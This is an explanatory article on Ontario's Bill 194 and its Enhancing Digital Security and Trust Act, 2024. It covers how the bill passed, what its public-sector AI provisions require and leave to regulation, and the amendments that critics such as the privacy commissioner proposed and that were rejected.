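# Ontario's Bill 194 and its rules on artificial intelligence in the public sector

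## What Bill 194 is and how it became law

Bill 194 is the usual name for Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*, a Canadian provincial law on how public bodies protect their computer systems, handle personal information and use artificial intelligence (AI). It received royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law, on 25 November 2024. The bill created a new statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA), which contains its AI provisions. The EDSTA allows the provincial government to tell hospitals, universities, municipalities and school boards what they must disclose about the AI they use, how they must manage its risks, and which uses are prohibited. It leaves almost all of these rules to later regulations, and its AI duties bind nobody until a regulation specifies the bodies and circumstances they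 apply to.

Ontario makes binding rules in more than one way, and much of the argument over Bill 194 was about which way suits AI. A statute starts as a bill in the Legislative Assembly, the province's single elected chamber, and must pass three votes, called readings. First reading only introduces the bill. At second reading, members debate its general aims. A committee then usually hears witnesses and goes through the text clause by clause, voting on amendments. Third reading is the last vote before royal assent. A regulation is as binding as a statute, but cabinet (formally the Lieutenant Governor in Council) or a single minister makes it under a power granted by a statute, without a vote in the Assembly.

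During the final debate, Chris Glover of the New Democratic Party (NDP), the official opposition, told students in the gallery that a statute normally sets out broad principles and ministers then write the rules that put them into effect. He complained that this bill had "very few guidelines" for the ministers to follow, according to the verbatim record for 25 November in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *43rd Parliament, 1st Session* (2024).

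The EDSTA also provides for a third instrument, the minister's directive. Public bodies must obey a directive, but the part of Ontario's Legislation Act, 2006 that governs how regulations are made and published does not apply to it. A directive can apply to the whole public sector or a single body. The minister may issue directives on cyber security and on the digital technology that school boards and children's aid societies (Ontario's child protection agencies) offer to people under 18. The Act does not give the minister power to issue directives on AI, so the government has to use regulations for it. Cabinet makes most of these regulations, and the minister sets technical standards.

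### Who and what the bill covers

The EDSTA applies to a "public sector entity", which it defines mostly by reference to two older laws on access to public records and the protection of personal information in them. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers ministries, provincial agencies, universities, colleges and hospitals. Its municipal counterpart, MFIPPA, covers municipalities, school boards and other local bodies. The EDSTA covers the institutions under both laws, except the Legislative Assembly, and adds children's aid societies. It does not cover private companies, but those that sell to the public sector may still be affected because their customers are likely to write the new requirements into contracts, as Cardy (2025) advised clients of the law firm Dentons in *Ontario's new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*.

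The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) oversees the province's access-to-information and privacy laws. Like the Auditor General, the commissioner is an independent officer of the legislature and does not answer to a minister. Patricia Kosseim was commissioner when the bill passed, and she became the critic of the bill people listened to most closely.

The bill has two schedules. Schedule 1, the EDSTA, has three parts. The first lets cabinet require public bodies to run cyber security programs and report incidents. The second is about AI. The third lets cabinet restrict the digital information about people under 18 that school boards and children's aid societies collect, use and disclose. Each part gives cabinet broad powers and the minister a narrower power to set technical standards.

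Schedule 2 amends FIPPA and is much more concrete. Institutions must assess privacy effects in writing before collecting personal information, and must notify the IPC and the people affected when a breach creates a real risk of significant harm. The IPC gains the power to review how an institution handles personal information, and must keep whistleblowers' identities confidential. The bill did not change MFIPPA, as the law firm Gowling WLG noted in *Ontario introduces Bill 194*, so a city can be subject to Schedule 1's AI rules but not to Schedule 2's new privacy duties.

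### What came before the bill

Ontario had been working on AI rules for three years when the minister introduced the bill. From 7 May to 4 June 2021, the government asked the public about a planned Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework, a set of policies for its own use of the technology. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* page lists three draft commitments: "No AI in secret", AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians. Under the first, people should know how, when and why the government uses an algorithm, and should be able to contest a mistaken decision.

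Respondents asked for more than disclosure, including human review on request, a public inventory of the tools in use, and regular audits. They ranked a set of individual rights, including rights to contest a decision and to opt out, first among possible steps towards transparency. The government said it would publish actions under each commitment that fall. Its current page on the policy, *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, keeps the three commitments as "strategic priorities" and now includes a directive for ministries and provincial agencies, which is separate from the EDSTA. The text of the EDSTA does not include the right to contest a decision.

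Two of the province's watchdogs wanted AI rules set in law rather than in a policy framework. On 25 May 2023, the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission jointly called for "effective guardrails" on public sector AI. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023) praised the 2021 framework as a foundation but called for "a binding set of robust and granular rules". The two bodies warned that AI systems often depend on huge volumes of personal information, which may have been collected unlawfully, and that removing names from the data does not remove bias from the results. They were also concerned that people may find it hard to understand or challenge a decision that a system helped to make. They noted that neither the European Union's proposed AI Act nor the federal bill then before Canada's Parliament would have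 applied to Ontario's public sector.

The minister's office replied that it was developing a trustworthy AI framework, according to *Ontario urged to develop guardrails on public sector use of AI*, a news report carried by FIPA, a British Columbia privacy group. This hardly answered the watchdogs, who had just said that the framework needed to be backed by binding rules.

The cyber security provisions, by contrast, drew on a 2022 expert panel report about making public bodies more resilient, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Broader Public Sector Cyber Security Strategy Report* (2024). The panel's recommendations included better training and more shared services between sectors. A series of attacks followed, which Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for the bill, cited whenever he spoke for it. In October 2023, criminals encrypted the Toronto Public Library's systems and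 stole employee data, disrupting services for months. That same month, a ransomware attack, in which intruders lock up data and demand payment, took critical systems at five southwestern Ontario hospitals offline for weeks, and recovery cost more than $7.5 million. Hamilton suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024 and spent millions rebuilding its network.

These cases are a good argument for the first part of Schedule 1 but have little bearing on the second, because none of them involved a public body's own use of AI. Glover gave the House examples that did. He said a new automated system in Michigan had led to 40,000 people being falsely accused of unemployment insurance fraud.

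### From introduction to royal assent

McCarthy introduced the bill on 13 May 2024. In a news release, which the government MPP Ernie Hardeman reposted as *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* (2024), the government spoke of "laying groundwork" for responsible AI and promised to consult the IPC, the Human Rights Commission, Indigenous partners and outside experts on the regulations. Anyone could comment through the province's online regulatory registry until 11 June, according to *Province Introduces Bill 194* (2024), a notice from AMCTO, an association of municipal managers. The Ontario Bar Association complained in its response, *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*, that it could not give useful feedback without knowing what the regulations and directives would require.

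Second reading debate began on 28 May and resumed after the summer, on 22 October. McCarthy later told the committee that the debate had finished that day, but the timetable in myparliament.ca's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* shows another sitting on 23 October. The government then shortened the process with a time allocation order, which sets in advance how long a bill's remaining stages may take. The House approved the order 62 to 38 on 29 October, and the bill passed second reading that afternoon without further debate.

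The order, which appears in full in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Votes and Proceedings* (2024) for that day, gave the committee little time. It set aside 14 and 15 November for hearings, with witnesses appearing in groups of three and each getting seven minutes for an opening statement. Written submissions closed on the evening of Friday 15 November and amendments were due by 5 p.m. the following Tuesday, so members had two working days to draft changes based on what they had heard. The committee had one day, 21 November, for clause-by-clause review, and from 7 p.m. it had to vote on whatever remained without debate. If it had not reported by 25 November, the order would have treated the bill as passed by the committee.

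McCarthy opened the hearings by defending the bill's design, as recorded in the committee transcript for 14 November, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). He argued that AI and cyber attacks change so quickly that the government has to be "nimble and agile", and that a power to make regulations lets it keep up. He said the bill would supply a common definition of AI and core principles, including "no AI in secret" and human judgment as a check on machines. The details would follow sector by sector, starting with school boards, hospitals and children's aid societies. For accountability, the government would post proposed regulations on the public registry and work with the IPC on them, and he would answer to the Assembly.

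This argument has some merit. By McCarthy's account, the legislature had hardly updated FIPPA in 30 years, and a detailed technical statute on AI could become outdated much faster. But the argument applies only to rules that are likely to need changing. The Bar Association accepted that the government needed room to respond to new technology, but still wanted the Act to contain everything that did not depend on that flexibility. McCarthy's safeguards were also mostly assurances. The phrase "No AI in secret" does not appear in the Act, whose preamble refers more generally to responsible, transparent, accountable and secure use, and the EDSTA does not require the government to consult the IPC or anyone else before making a regulation.

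In his first question to the minister, Glover said the government had held private consultations "all summer long" and invited only the governing Conservatives. He argued that if the bill had cleared second reading in the spring, a committee with members from every party could have heard the same people in public. McCarthy replied that his officials had consulted for years before the bill existed, that the second reading debate had been robust, and that the conversations were "just beginning" because regulations were still to come. He did not say whether any opposition member had been invited to the summer meetings. The registry had been open to all until June, so the consultation was not entirely private, but "private" seems a fair word for the round tables and chamber of commerce visits that McCarthy had just listed.

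The committee changed very little. On 21 November it passed two government amendments to section 1 of the EDSTA, which contains the definitions, each by six votes to one with Glover against. One updated the minister's title, because the ministry had added "Procurement" to its name since May. The other removed the Legislative Assembly from the definition of a public sector entity. Brian Riddell, who moved it, offered no explanation at first, and Glover had to ask the legislature's lawyers what it did. The transcript for that day, Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), records that Riddell's colleague Brian Saunderson then said it preserved the separation of powers between the legislature and the executive. Without the change, cabinet could have regulated how the Assembly uses AI. Glover thought that members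 should follow the same rules as the rest of the public sector. Cardy considered this exclusion the only notable difference between the bill as introduced and the bill as passed; the committee voted down all 32 opposition amendments.

The bill went through its last steps on the afternoon of Monday 25 November, when the committee reported it and the House moved to third reading, with 55 minutes for debate. McCarthy asked for unanimous support. Glover began by saying "We need this bill", then said that it did a couple of things, "but none of them well". Ted Hsu, a Liberal, also welcomed the bill, but found it "very strange" to limit debate on a subject that would matter for so long, without even allowing questions to the speakers.

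The acting Speaker put the question and declared the motion carried. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Votes and Proceedings* (2024) for 25 November give no count or names, so there is no official record of who supported the bill at the end. Members could have had a recorded vote, as they did earlier that afternoon when they voted 66 to 27 on a highways bill. The bill then received royal assent before the House rose at 4:46 p.m., but the EDSTA still needed a proclamation to bring it into force.

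## What the Act says about artificial intelligence

The EDSTA came into force on 29 January 2025. Section 1 defines an AI system, sections 5 and 6 set out duties for public bodies, and sections 7 and 8 let cabinet and the minister set the details of those duties. Sections 12 to 16 apply to the whole Act, and most of them limit the effect of its rules. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent law reform agency, complained in its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) that the AI part was only a page and a half long.

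### What counts as using AI

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* defines an artificial intelligence system as a "machine-based system" that "infers from the input it receives in order to generate outputs", whether its objectives are explicit or implicit. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as long as they can influence a physical or virtual environment.

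Most of this wording matches the definition in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an international standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

Ontario's definition differs slightly from the OECD's. Under the OECD's wording, a system infers "how to generate" its outputs, while under Ontario's it infers "in order to generate" them. Read literally, Ontario's version is a little wider, because a program that applies fixed rules can draw a conclusion from someone's data without working out how to do so. A court might well treat the two phrases as equivalent. Ontario also left out a sentence about how AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. That probably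 makes no difference, since the sentence does not exclude any systems from the definition.

Ontario's only substantive addition to the definition is a power for cabinet to prescribe other systems as AI. For example, cabinet could prescribe a traditional scoring formula that ranks housing applicants if it was unclear whether the formula "infers" anything. Cabinet has no matching power to remove systems from the definition, which is broad enough to include a spam filter or a route planner.

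Under the Act, a public body is using AI if it relies on a publicly available tool, a system it built or bought, or a system that someone else developed on its behalf. A hospital is therefore not exempt just because a vendor built its software. The law firm Fasken gives ChatGPT as an example of a publicly available tool in *Cyber Security, Artificial Intelligence and Enhanced Privacy Regulation* (2024). It is less clear whether the rules apply when an employee uses a free chatbot without the employer's knowledge, because the Act does not define when an employee's use counts as the public body's own.

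The Act can also cover a wide range of AI users. Blakes' *New Ontario Bill 194 to Regulate Public Sector Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another law firm's summary, lists transit commissions, public library boards, conservation authorities and police service boards among the local bodies it can cover.

### The duties in section 5

Section 5 applies to a public body only if a regulation names the body, or a group it belongs to, and the body uses or intends to use AI in circumstances that a regulation describes. The LCO proposed dropping both conditions. The second is easy to defend because the definition of AI is so broad that, without that condition, a library would have to explain its spam filter to the public. The first is harder to justify on that ground, since a well-drafted list of circumstances could exclude trivial uses at every public body.

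The words "intend to use" allow the duties to begin before a public body starts using a system. This could matter a good deal, because a city that has to consider risks before it signs a contract can still choose another product.

Once both conditions are met, the body must first give the public information about its use of the system. The Act does not specify what information, so a regulation could require anything from a line on a website to a detailed record of the system's purpose, data and test results.

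It must then develop and implement an "accountability framework", a term the Act does not define. Section 7 gives some idea of what the drafters meant, since it lets cabinet require that a framework assign roles to particular people and that the body document how it uses and monitors the system.

The risk management duty requires a body only to take "such steps as may be prescribed" to manage the risks of its AI system. The body does not have to keep those risks below any particular level, and the section mentions no specific risk, such as bias or error. A body that took every step cabinet prescribed would comply even if its system later treated people unfairly. If its staff noticed a danger that the prescribed steps did not cover, this duty would not require them to act on it.

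Section 5 also requires the body to meet any other requirements that cabinet prescribes, and forbids it to use AI in ways the regulations prohibit. The Act itself does not prohibit any use of AI. A ban under section 5 would bind only the bodies named for that section, so a ban across the whole public sector would require naming every public sector body.

These duties depend on the regulations to different degrees. If cabinet named hospitals and described the circumstances in which the duties apply, but made no other regulations, the duties about risk, requirements and prohibitions would have no content, because each consists entirely of what a regulation prescribes. The duties to inform the public and adopt a framework might still have some force, since the Act itself imposes them and leaves only the manner to regulation, though a hospital could argue that it cannot act "in accordance with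 the regulations" when there are none on the subject.

### Disclosure and human oversight in section 6

Section 6 applies only to bodies that Cabinet names separately for that section. Its duties arise when such a body is "using" AI in prescribed circumstances, not when it only intends to use it.

A body subject to section 6 must disclose information about its use of the system. Section 5 imposes a similar duty, but it requires information for "the public", while section 6 does not identify a recipient. The most likely explanation is that section 6 lets cabinet require notice to the people directly affected, such as a message telling callers that a machine is answering. The section's heading, "Specific uses", fits that reading, but the text does not settle it.

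The body must also ensure that an individual oversees the use of the system and provides additional information about it. This is the closest the Act comes to the human check on machines that McCarthy promised the committee, but it is fairly weak. The overseer does not have to review each decision, and the section does not give that person authority to overrule the system or shut it down. Cabinet could add that duty and those powers by regulation, or it could require only a named contact who answers questions.

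Ontario borrowed the OECD's definition of AI but left some of the OECD's principles out of the Act. The OECD recommends that people harmed by an AI system should get information that lets them challenge its output, and that humans should be able to override a system that misbehaves. Sections 5 and 6 guarantee neither, and the LCO objected that the bill also did not require public bodies to explain their decisions.

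### What cabinet and the minister can decide

Section 7 gives cabinet a general power to make regulations "governing the use of artificial intelligence systems by public sector entities", followed by a long list of examples. Besides choosing the bodies and circumstances, cabinet may decide:

- what information bodies must give the public or disclose under section 6, how and when they must provide and update it, and what they may leave out;
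- what accountability frameworks must contain, when bodies must update them, and what records to keep about each phase of a system's use, its performance and its monitoring;
- which steps bodies must take to manage risks, including reporting and record-keeping;
- which purposes a body may use a system for, and which uses are prohibited;
- how the overseer must do the job, and whether to tell people how they can make inquiries.

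Because the list follows the word "including", cabinet can probably go beyond it. For instance, it could require a body to explain a decision or to have a person reconsider it. But section 7 provides only that cabinet "may" make regulations, and it sets no deadline or minimum content for them.

Cabinet may also exempt bodies from providing information in specified circumstances. Some exemptions make sense, since a tax office that published exactly how it detects fraud would help people avoid detection. But the Act does not limit exemptions to such cases or require the government to justify them. Cabinet could exempt a whole category of systems because disclosure would be inconvenient, which would be hard to reconcile with McCarthy's phrase "no AI in secret".

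The minister's power in section 8 is narrower in subject but simpler to use. The minister may set technical standards for AI and choose which public bodies must meet them. These do not have to be the bodies cabinet has named for sections 5 and 6, and section 8 does not mention prescribed circumstances. The Act does not define "technical standard". A required level of accuracy or a format for keeping records would probably qualify, but a rule about which decisions to leave to humans looks more like policy, which section 7 leaves to cabinet. Section 16 lets cabinet prescribe anything else the Act leaves to regulations, apart from matters reserved for the minister.

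Both kinds of rule are regulations, so Part III of the Government of Ontario's *Legislation Act, 2006* (2006) applies to them. A regulation has no effect until the government files it with the Registrar of Regulations. It must then appear promptly on the province's e-Laws website and, normally within a month, in *The Ontario Gazette*, the official journal. Unless the regulation or its parent Act provides otherwise, it binds people only once they have actual notice of it or the day of its publication ends, whichever comes first. A committee of the Assembly can examine how the government has used its power to make any regulation and question the minister about it, but may not consider whether the policy is a good one. Part III does not require the government to publish a draft or consult anyone before making a regulation.

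A minister's directive requires none of these steps, and the EDSTA does not require the minister to publish it. The minister can issue directives only under section 4 (cyber security) and section 11 (children's digital technology), so general AI rules under the Act have to go through the process for regulations. This requirement is a safeguard that the cyber security part lacks.

The Act's other provisions may also cover some uses of AI. If a school board gives its pupils an AI tutor, a section 11 directive could presumably cover it, because the tutor is digital technology for people under 18. A cyber security directive could probably require hospital staff to keep patient records out of public chatbots, because the Act's definition of cyber security includes the confidentiality of digital information.

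### What happens when a public body breaks the rules

The Act sets no penalty for breaking its AI rules, gives the public no way to complain, and provides no regulator to investigate. Schedule 2 of the same bill is much stronger on privacy. Fasken explained that it lets people complain to the IPC about a privacy breach, allows the commissioner to order an institution to stop or change a practice, and makes it an offence to wilfully collect or use personal information unlawfully. Kosseim called the lack of explicit independent oversight of AI a cause for concern, as Singh reported in *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings* (2024).

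Sections 12 and 13 also make the rules harder to enforce in court. To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Under section 12, neither the EDSTA nor anything made under it creates such a duty in private law. Fasken read this as protection against claims based on a failure to comply with the Act, but not against litigation in general. Someone who could already sue a hospital for careless treatment could presumably still sue if the carelessness involved an AI system.

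Under section 13, a failure to comply "does not affect the validity" of a decision, policy or other instrument. If a regulation required a city to disclose that it used AI to assess benefit claims, and the city did not, the EDSTA would not invalidate its refusal of a claim. There is a practical case for this, because one missing notice could otherwise throw thousands of decisions into doubt. But section 13 covers serious failures as well as technical ones, and would protect a decision that a body reached with a prohibited system. The claimant would have to challenge the refusal on another ground, such as discrimination or an unfair procedure. A court might order the city to publish the notice, since section 13 does not excuse the failure, but that would not help the claimant.

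Under section 14, if the EDSTA conflicts with another Act or regulation, the other one prevails. This stops an AI regulation from weakening privacy or human rights law. It also means that a conflicting regulation under, say, the Education Act would override an AI safeguard, even if cabinet had made that regulation without considering AI.

Under section 15, if a directive from the Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that sets rules for the government's own administration, conflicts with an EDSTA directive, the Management Board's directive prevails. This has little direct effect on AI because section 15 does not apply to regulations.

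### An example: ranking pupils for extra support

Suppose a school board buys a system that ranks pupils by how much they would benefit from extra reading help. The vendor trained it on the records of past pupils, and it uses marks, attendance and teachers' notes. Staff then offer places to the highest-ranked pupils.

Section 1 covers this purchase. The system infers something about each child from data and produces a recommendation that affects who gets help. The board is a public sector entity, and buying the system instead of building it makes no difference. If the product were a spreadsheet with weights that staff had chosen, it would be less certain that section 1 covered it, and cabinet might have to prescribe it as an AI system.

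The board's duties would still depend on further rules:

| Duty | Trigger | What a regulation would still have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the public (s. 5) | Cabinet names school boards for section 5 and describes circumstances that include ranking pupils | What to publish, where and when, and any exemptions |
| Adopt an accountability framework (s. 5) | Same as above | Its contents, who is responsible and what records to keep |
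| Manage risks (s. 5) | Same as above | Every step the board must take |
| Meet requirements and avoid prohibited uses (s. 5) | Same as above | The requirements and prohibitions themselves |
| Disclose information (s. 6) | Cabinet names school boards for section 6 and the board uses the system in prescribed circumstances | Who receives the information, and what it must include |
| Provide human oversight and further information (s. 6) | Same as for disclosure under section 6 | What the overseer must check and what they must tell people |
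| Meet technical standards (s. 8) | The minister names school boards | The standards |

If cabinet named every school board for both sections, and described the circumstances as any use of AI to help decide which pupils receive a service, the section 5 duties would begin once a board intended to use such a system, probably before it signed the contract. Cabinet could then use its section 7 powers to require the board to publish a description of the system and make a senior official responsible for it. If the system ranked pupils, cabinet could tell the board to test whether the ranking misses children who have recently arrived in Canada. It could also let the board use the ranking for reading support but not for discipline, or prohibit the ranking of children.

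Under section 6, cabinet could require the board to tell parents about the ranking and to have a teacher oversee it. The regulation would have to specify whether that teacher looks at every child near the cut-off or only reviews the results once a year. This would make a large difference to a child whom the system had ranked wrongly. The minister could also set an accuracy standard under section 8.

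Without such regulations, the AI sections require nothing of the board. It can buy the system, run it and act on the ranking without telling anyone, testing the system or appointing someone to oversee it. This was still the case in September 2026, when an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), described the Act's expected benefits as dependent on the government approving regulations.

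Other rules would fill only part of the gap. The Government of Ontario's *Digital Technology Affecting Individuals Under Age 18* (2026), a regulation under a different part of the EDSTA, names every school board, but only for section 9, which deals with children's data. If the vendor received the pupils' personal data, the board would have to tell parents of children under 16 what it was sharing and why, and give older pupils a similar notice directly. It would not have to explain how the ranking works or where their child ranked. The government's internal AI directive would not apply, because it covers ministries and provincial agencies, according to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page. The board would still have to obey privacy law and the Ontario Human Rights Code. Parents who suspected that the system discriminated against disabled children could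 bring a human rights claim, but only if they found out that the board was using it.

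## What the critics asked for and how the government answered

Almost nobody who commented on the bill's AI provisions wanted the government to drop them. The argument was mostly about how much protection to write into the Act itself. The Ontario Bar Association commended the government for acting and thought safeguards were important because the use of AI was "inevitable". IBM Canada and AMCTO, the municipal managers' association, both called the bill a good first step. Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, made 28 recommendations for changing the bill but still described it as "a crucial piece of legislation" in her *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024), which she sent to the legislature that June.

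Glover turned many of Kosseim's proposals into amendments. The committee had 32 numbered amendments before it on 21 November, two from the government and 30 from the NDP. It passed the government's two and voted down 27 of the NDP's. Glover withdrew one, and the chair ruled the other two out of order, according to that day's transcript, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024). Riddell gave the government's reasons for opposing most of the amendments to Schedule 1. When the committee reached Schedule 2, he mostly said that he was ready to vote.

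### Principles in the Act or in regulations

Kosseim accepted that technical detail belonged in regulations, but she wanted the basic values in the statute. She first recommended a purpose clause, an opening section that states what an Act is for and guides how the rest is interpreted. The bill had only a preamble. She said a preamble does not have the force of law by itself and courts may interpret it inconsistently. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had also proposed a purpose clause.

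Kosseim then asked the government to write six principles for AI into the Act. Public bodies would have to ensure that their systems were:

- valid and reliable, which meant passing independent tests before adoption and working as intended in the place where the body used them;
- safe, with monitoring throughout a system's life;
- protective of privacy, with clear legal authority for the personal data a system used, including in training;
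- transparent, so that people would know when AI had made a decision about them and the body could explain how;
- accountable, with an assessment of the likely effects and a way for people to challenge decisions;
- "human rights affirming", which meant designing systems to correct past discrimination, because a system that applies the same logic to everyone can still perpetuate it.

Kosseim also warned the government about a federal precedent, which she called a "cautionary tale". The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, had initially left most obligations to regulations, and she said the resulting criticism eventually made the federal government change its approach. The comparison is fair because the two governments had drafted their bills in much the same way.

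Glover asked McCarthy at the hearings whether he would add a statement of these principles. McCarthy answered that the bill already built on the province's trustworthy AI framework. When Glover pressed him on human rights, he said that "the bill speaks for itself", as the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP054* (2024) records. Kosseim answered his argument about flexibility by saying that she could not imagine a day when Ontarians would not want AI to be safe, accountable and transparent, so she saw little risk of such principles becoming outdated. Nabilah Chowdhury of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research argued that a law based on principles would need fewer amendments as the technology changed.

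The NDP's main attempt to add principles, amendment 4, would have required the minister to develop a governance framework that everyone acting under the Act had to follow. The framework's first item closely followed Scassa's wording, and several others came from Kosseim. The NDP also added requirements to store Ontario data in Ontario, support Ontario creators through procurement and protect election data, none of which was in Kosseim's purpose clause.

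Riddell objected that the amendment was complicated, largely duplicated existing frameworks and reduced flexibility. His criticism of the drafting was fair, since a rule on where to store data has little to do with whether an AI system is safe. His criticism about duplication was weaker, because the trustworthy AI framework did not cover hospitals and cities, which had only general privacy and human rights law to rely on.

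Amendment 4 lost six to one. The committee never voted on Kosseim's shorter purpose clause, because nobody moved it separately and the time allocation order prevented members from rewriting amendments during the meeting. Glover's last amendment would have added a brief statement about privacy, human rights and safe AI to the preamble. The chair ruled it out of order. After second reading, a committee can make a substantive change to a preamble only if other amendments make it necessary, and the committee had passed none that did.

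Glover told the committee that nearly every witness supported the six principles. Some of that support appears lukewarm in the transcript of the second day of hearings (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP055*, 2024). David Arbuckle of AMCTO said only that more information was better than less, and Tiéoulé Traoré of IBM wanted to check the wording against international practice first.

Glover and Saunderson also disagreed about what Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, had told them. Both could find support in his answers, since he said "potentially, yes" to putting the principles in the AI provisions but later worried that guardrails would limit the government's flexibility. He had come to speak about the cyber security sections, where there is a stronger case for leaving the details to regulations because attackers change their methods quickly.

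### Risk levels and banned uses

Kosseim also wanted the Act to apply stricter rules to AI systems that could do more harm. Her director of technology, Christopher Parsons, told the committee that high-risk systems were those that could seriously affect someone's life in ways that were hard to reverse. His examples were scoring people for bail and cutting off vulnerable people's benefits. Under this approach, public bodies could deploy a system more quickly if its mistakes were minor and easy to undo.

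IBM agreed with the regulator on this, and Traoré asked the province to "regulate risk, not algorithm". Susie Lindsay, counsel at the LCO, also supported risk categories, but thought that dividing systems only into "high impact" and everything else would be too blunt. None of the amendments proposed such categories. Amendment 4 would have required a risk assessment before a public body developed or deployed AI, but not different rules for different levels of risk. Cabinet could still set such rules by regulation.

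Some uses were so unacceptable, in Kosseim's view, that the Act should ban them outright, with cabinet free to add others later. She took her examples from Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act:

- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause harm;
- social scores that lead to unfair treatment;
- facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
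- predictions that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits.

Amendment 12 included versions of all four and would also have banned "automated decision making" and any use of AI to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Riddell called this over-restrictive, and he was probably right about those two bans. A public body subject to the first could not have used AI to approve a routine application automatically, and the second might have covered a system that identifies pupils who need help with reading. Kosseim had asked for something narrower, that people be able to opt out of automated decisions in favour of a human "where appropriate".

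But the government could have rejected those two items and kept the rest. Riddell never explained why a public body might need to scrape faces from the internet or predict crimes from people's personalities. He said existing ethical guidelines and oversight were enough, and that statutory bans could hold back useful innovation. The amendment lost six to one, but cabinet can still ban any of the listed practices by regulation, so Glover also overstated his case when he told the government members that voting against the amendment meant voting for each practice.

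### Disclosure and complaints

The LCO's written submission recommended seven changes to the bill's wording and three commitments the province could make. Lindsay told the committee that public bodies should list all their AI systems in a public registry and tell people when AI had made a decision about them. Riskier systems would also need safeguards such as independent audits, explanations of their results, and measures to reduce bias.

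Nye Thomas, executive director of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), said Ontario did not have to start from scratch because other jurisdictions had already learned what worked. He did not want anything like the EU's AI Act, which he said ran to 140 pages, but he thought Ontario's bill "just isn't quite at the starting line yet". Lindsay said the LCO would support the bill if the government accepted all of the commission's amendments.

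The committee did not vote on a registry or on individual notices. The closest proposal was amendment 10, on the duty in section 5 to inform the public. Riddell said that publishing detailed information about AI systems could help hackers find weaknesses. Glover replied that the amendment was meant only to let people know when they were dealing with AI. He described an Australian program that had wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people over welfare payments.

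Neither man described the amendment accurately. Section 5 already required the public bodies it covered to provide information about their use of AI, so the amendment added only a duty to publish the results of any compliance assessment. Riddell's objection to disclosing how a body used AI therefore applied equally to the government's own bill. Glover wrongly suggested that the amendment would guarantee a notice to each person dealing with an AI system. By Glover's account, the program in his Australian example compared annual pay records with the income people had reported, and such a simple calculation might not count as AI under Ontario's definition.

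The more modest Amendment 11 would have required every accountability framework under section 5 to include a process for people inside or outside the organisation to report complaints and concerns, and rules on keeping records of them. Riddell said that cabinet could already require this by regulation, and that a single process in the Act might not suit every body. But the amendment would have let each body design its own process within the regulations. It would have given someone harmed by an AI system at least one place to complain. Both amendments lost six to one.

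### Human rights and criminal justice

The government's main argument against adding human rights language was that the law already protected those rights. Saunderson said that the Ontario Human Rights Code took precedence over the bill and that counsel for the Ontario Human Rights Commission had acknowledged this. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (2024) said in its submission that all other Ontario legislation must be consistent with the Code, but it still asked the government to embed human rights principles in the public sector's use of AI.

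Lindsay argued that human rights law might not be enough, because people usually rely on it after something has gone wrong, when they bring a claim and a tribunal or court looks back at what happened. She also said that governments in Australia, the Netherlands and elsewhere had used discriminatory AI systems despite having similar human rights laws. Finlay, however, considered the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and existing statutes sufficient. Lindsay's argument is more persuasive, because someone may never learn that an algorithm played a part in refusing them a benefit, and a duty to test the system beforehand would not depend on that person bringing a claim.

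Glover argued instead that the government had used the Charter's "notwithstanding" clause to override Charter rights in three bills, and that one of them had also overridden the Human Rights Code. He therefore wanted human rights protections in this Act as well. Saunderson replied that adding them would not stop a legislature from overriding rights again. He was right, since a later statute could override a clause in the EDSTA just as easily. The chair twice ruled that Glover had strayed from the amendment and then called the vote.

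The committee heard from five organisations on 15 November, none of them a civil liberties group. Thomas told the committee that the bill did not cover AI in the criminal justice system. He considered the riskiest systems to be facial recognition, predictive policing and algorithms used in bail and sentencing, because they affect people's liberty and right to due process. He said some police services had used Clearview, a facial recognition product, to compare suspects with images from the internet.

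Thomas seems to have been wrong about the police. MFIPPA's definition of an institution includes police service boards, the civilian bodies that oversee local forces, so the EDSTA can cover them. It can also cover the Ontario Provincial Police, which is part of a ministry. His claim is more accurate for the courts. They are not institutions under FIPPA or MFIPPA, so cabinet probably could not use the EDSTA to regulate a judge's use of a sentencing algorithm.

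He was right that the bill did not guarantee rules for police use of AI, and the sectors McCarthy planned to start with did not include the police.

### Independent oversight and consultation

Kosseim's most basic objection was that the government would make the rules for AI and also be the only body checking whether anyone followed them. She called this a "self-governing model" and said that Ontarians would not reasonably expect it for something that could affect their fundamental rights. At the hearings she pointed to Quebec's privacy law, the federal Bill C-27, a new Alberta bill and Ontario's own 2021 white paper. She said that under all of them a privacy commissioner would oversee how organisations use personal information in automated decisions.

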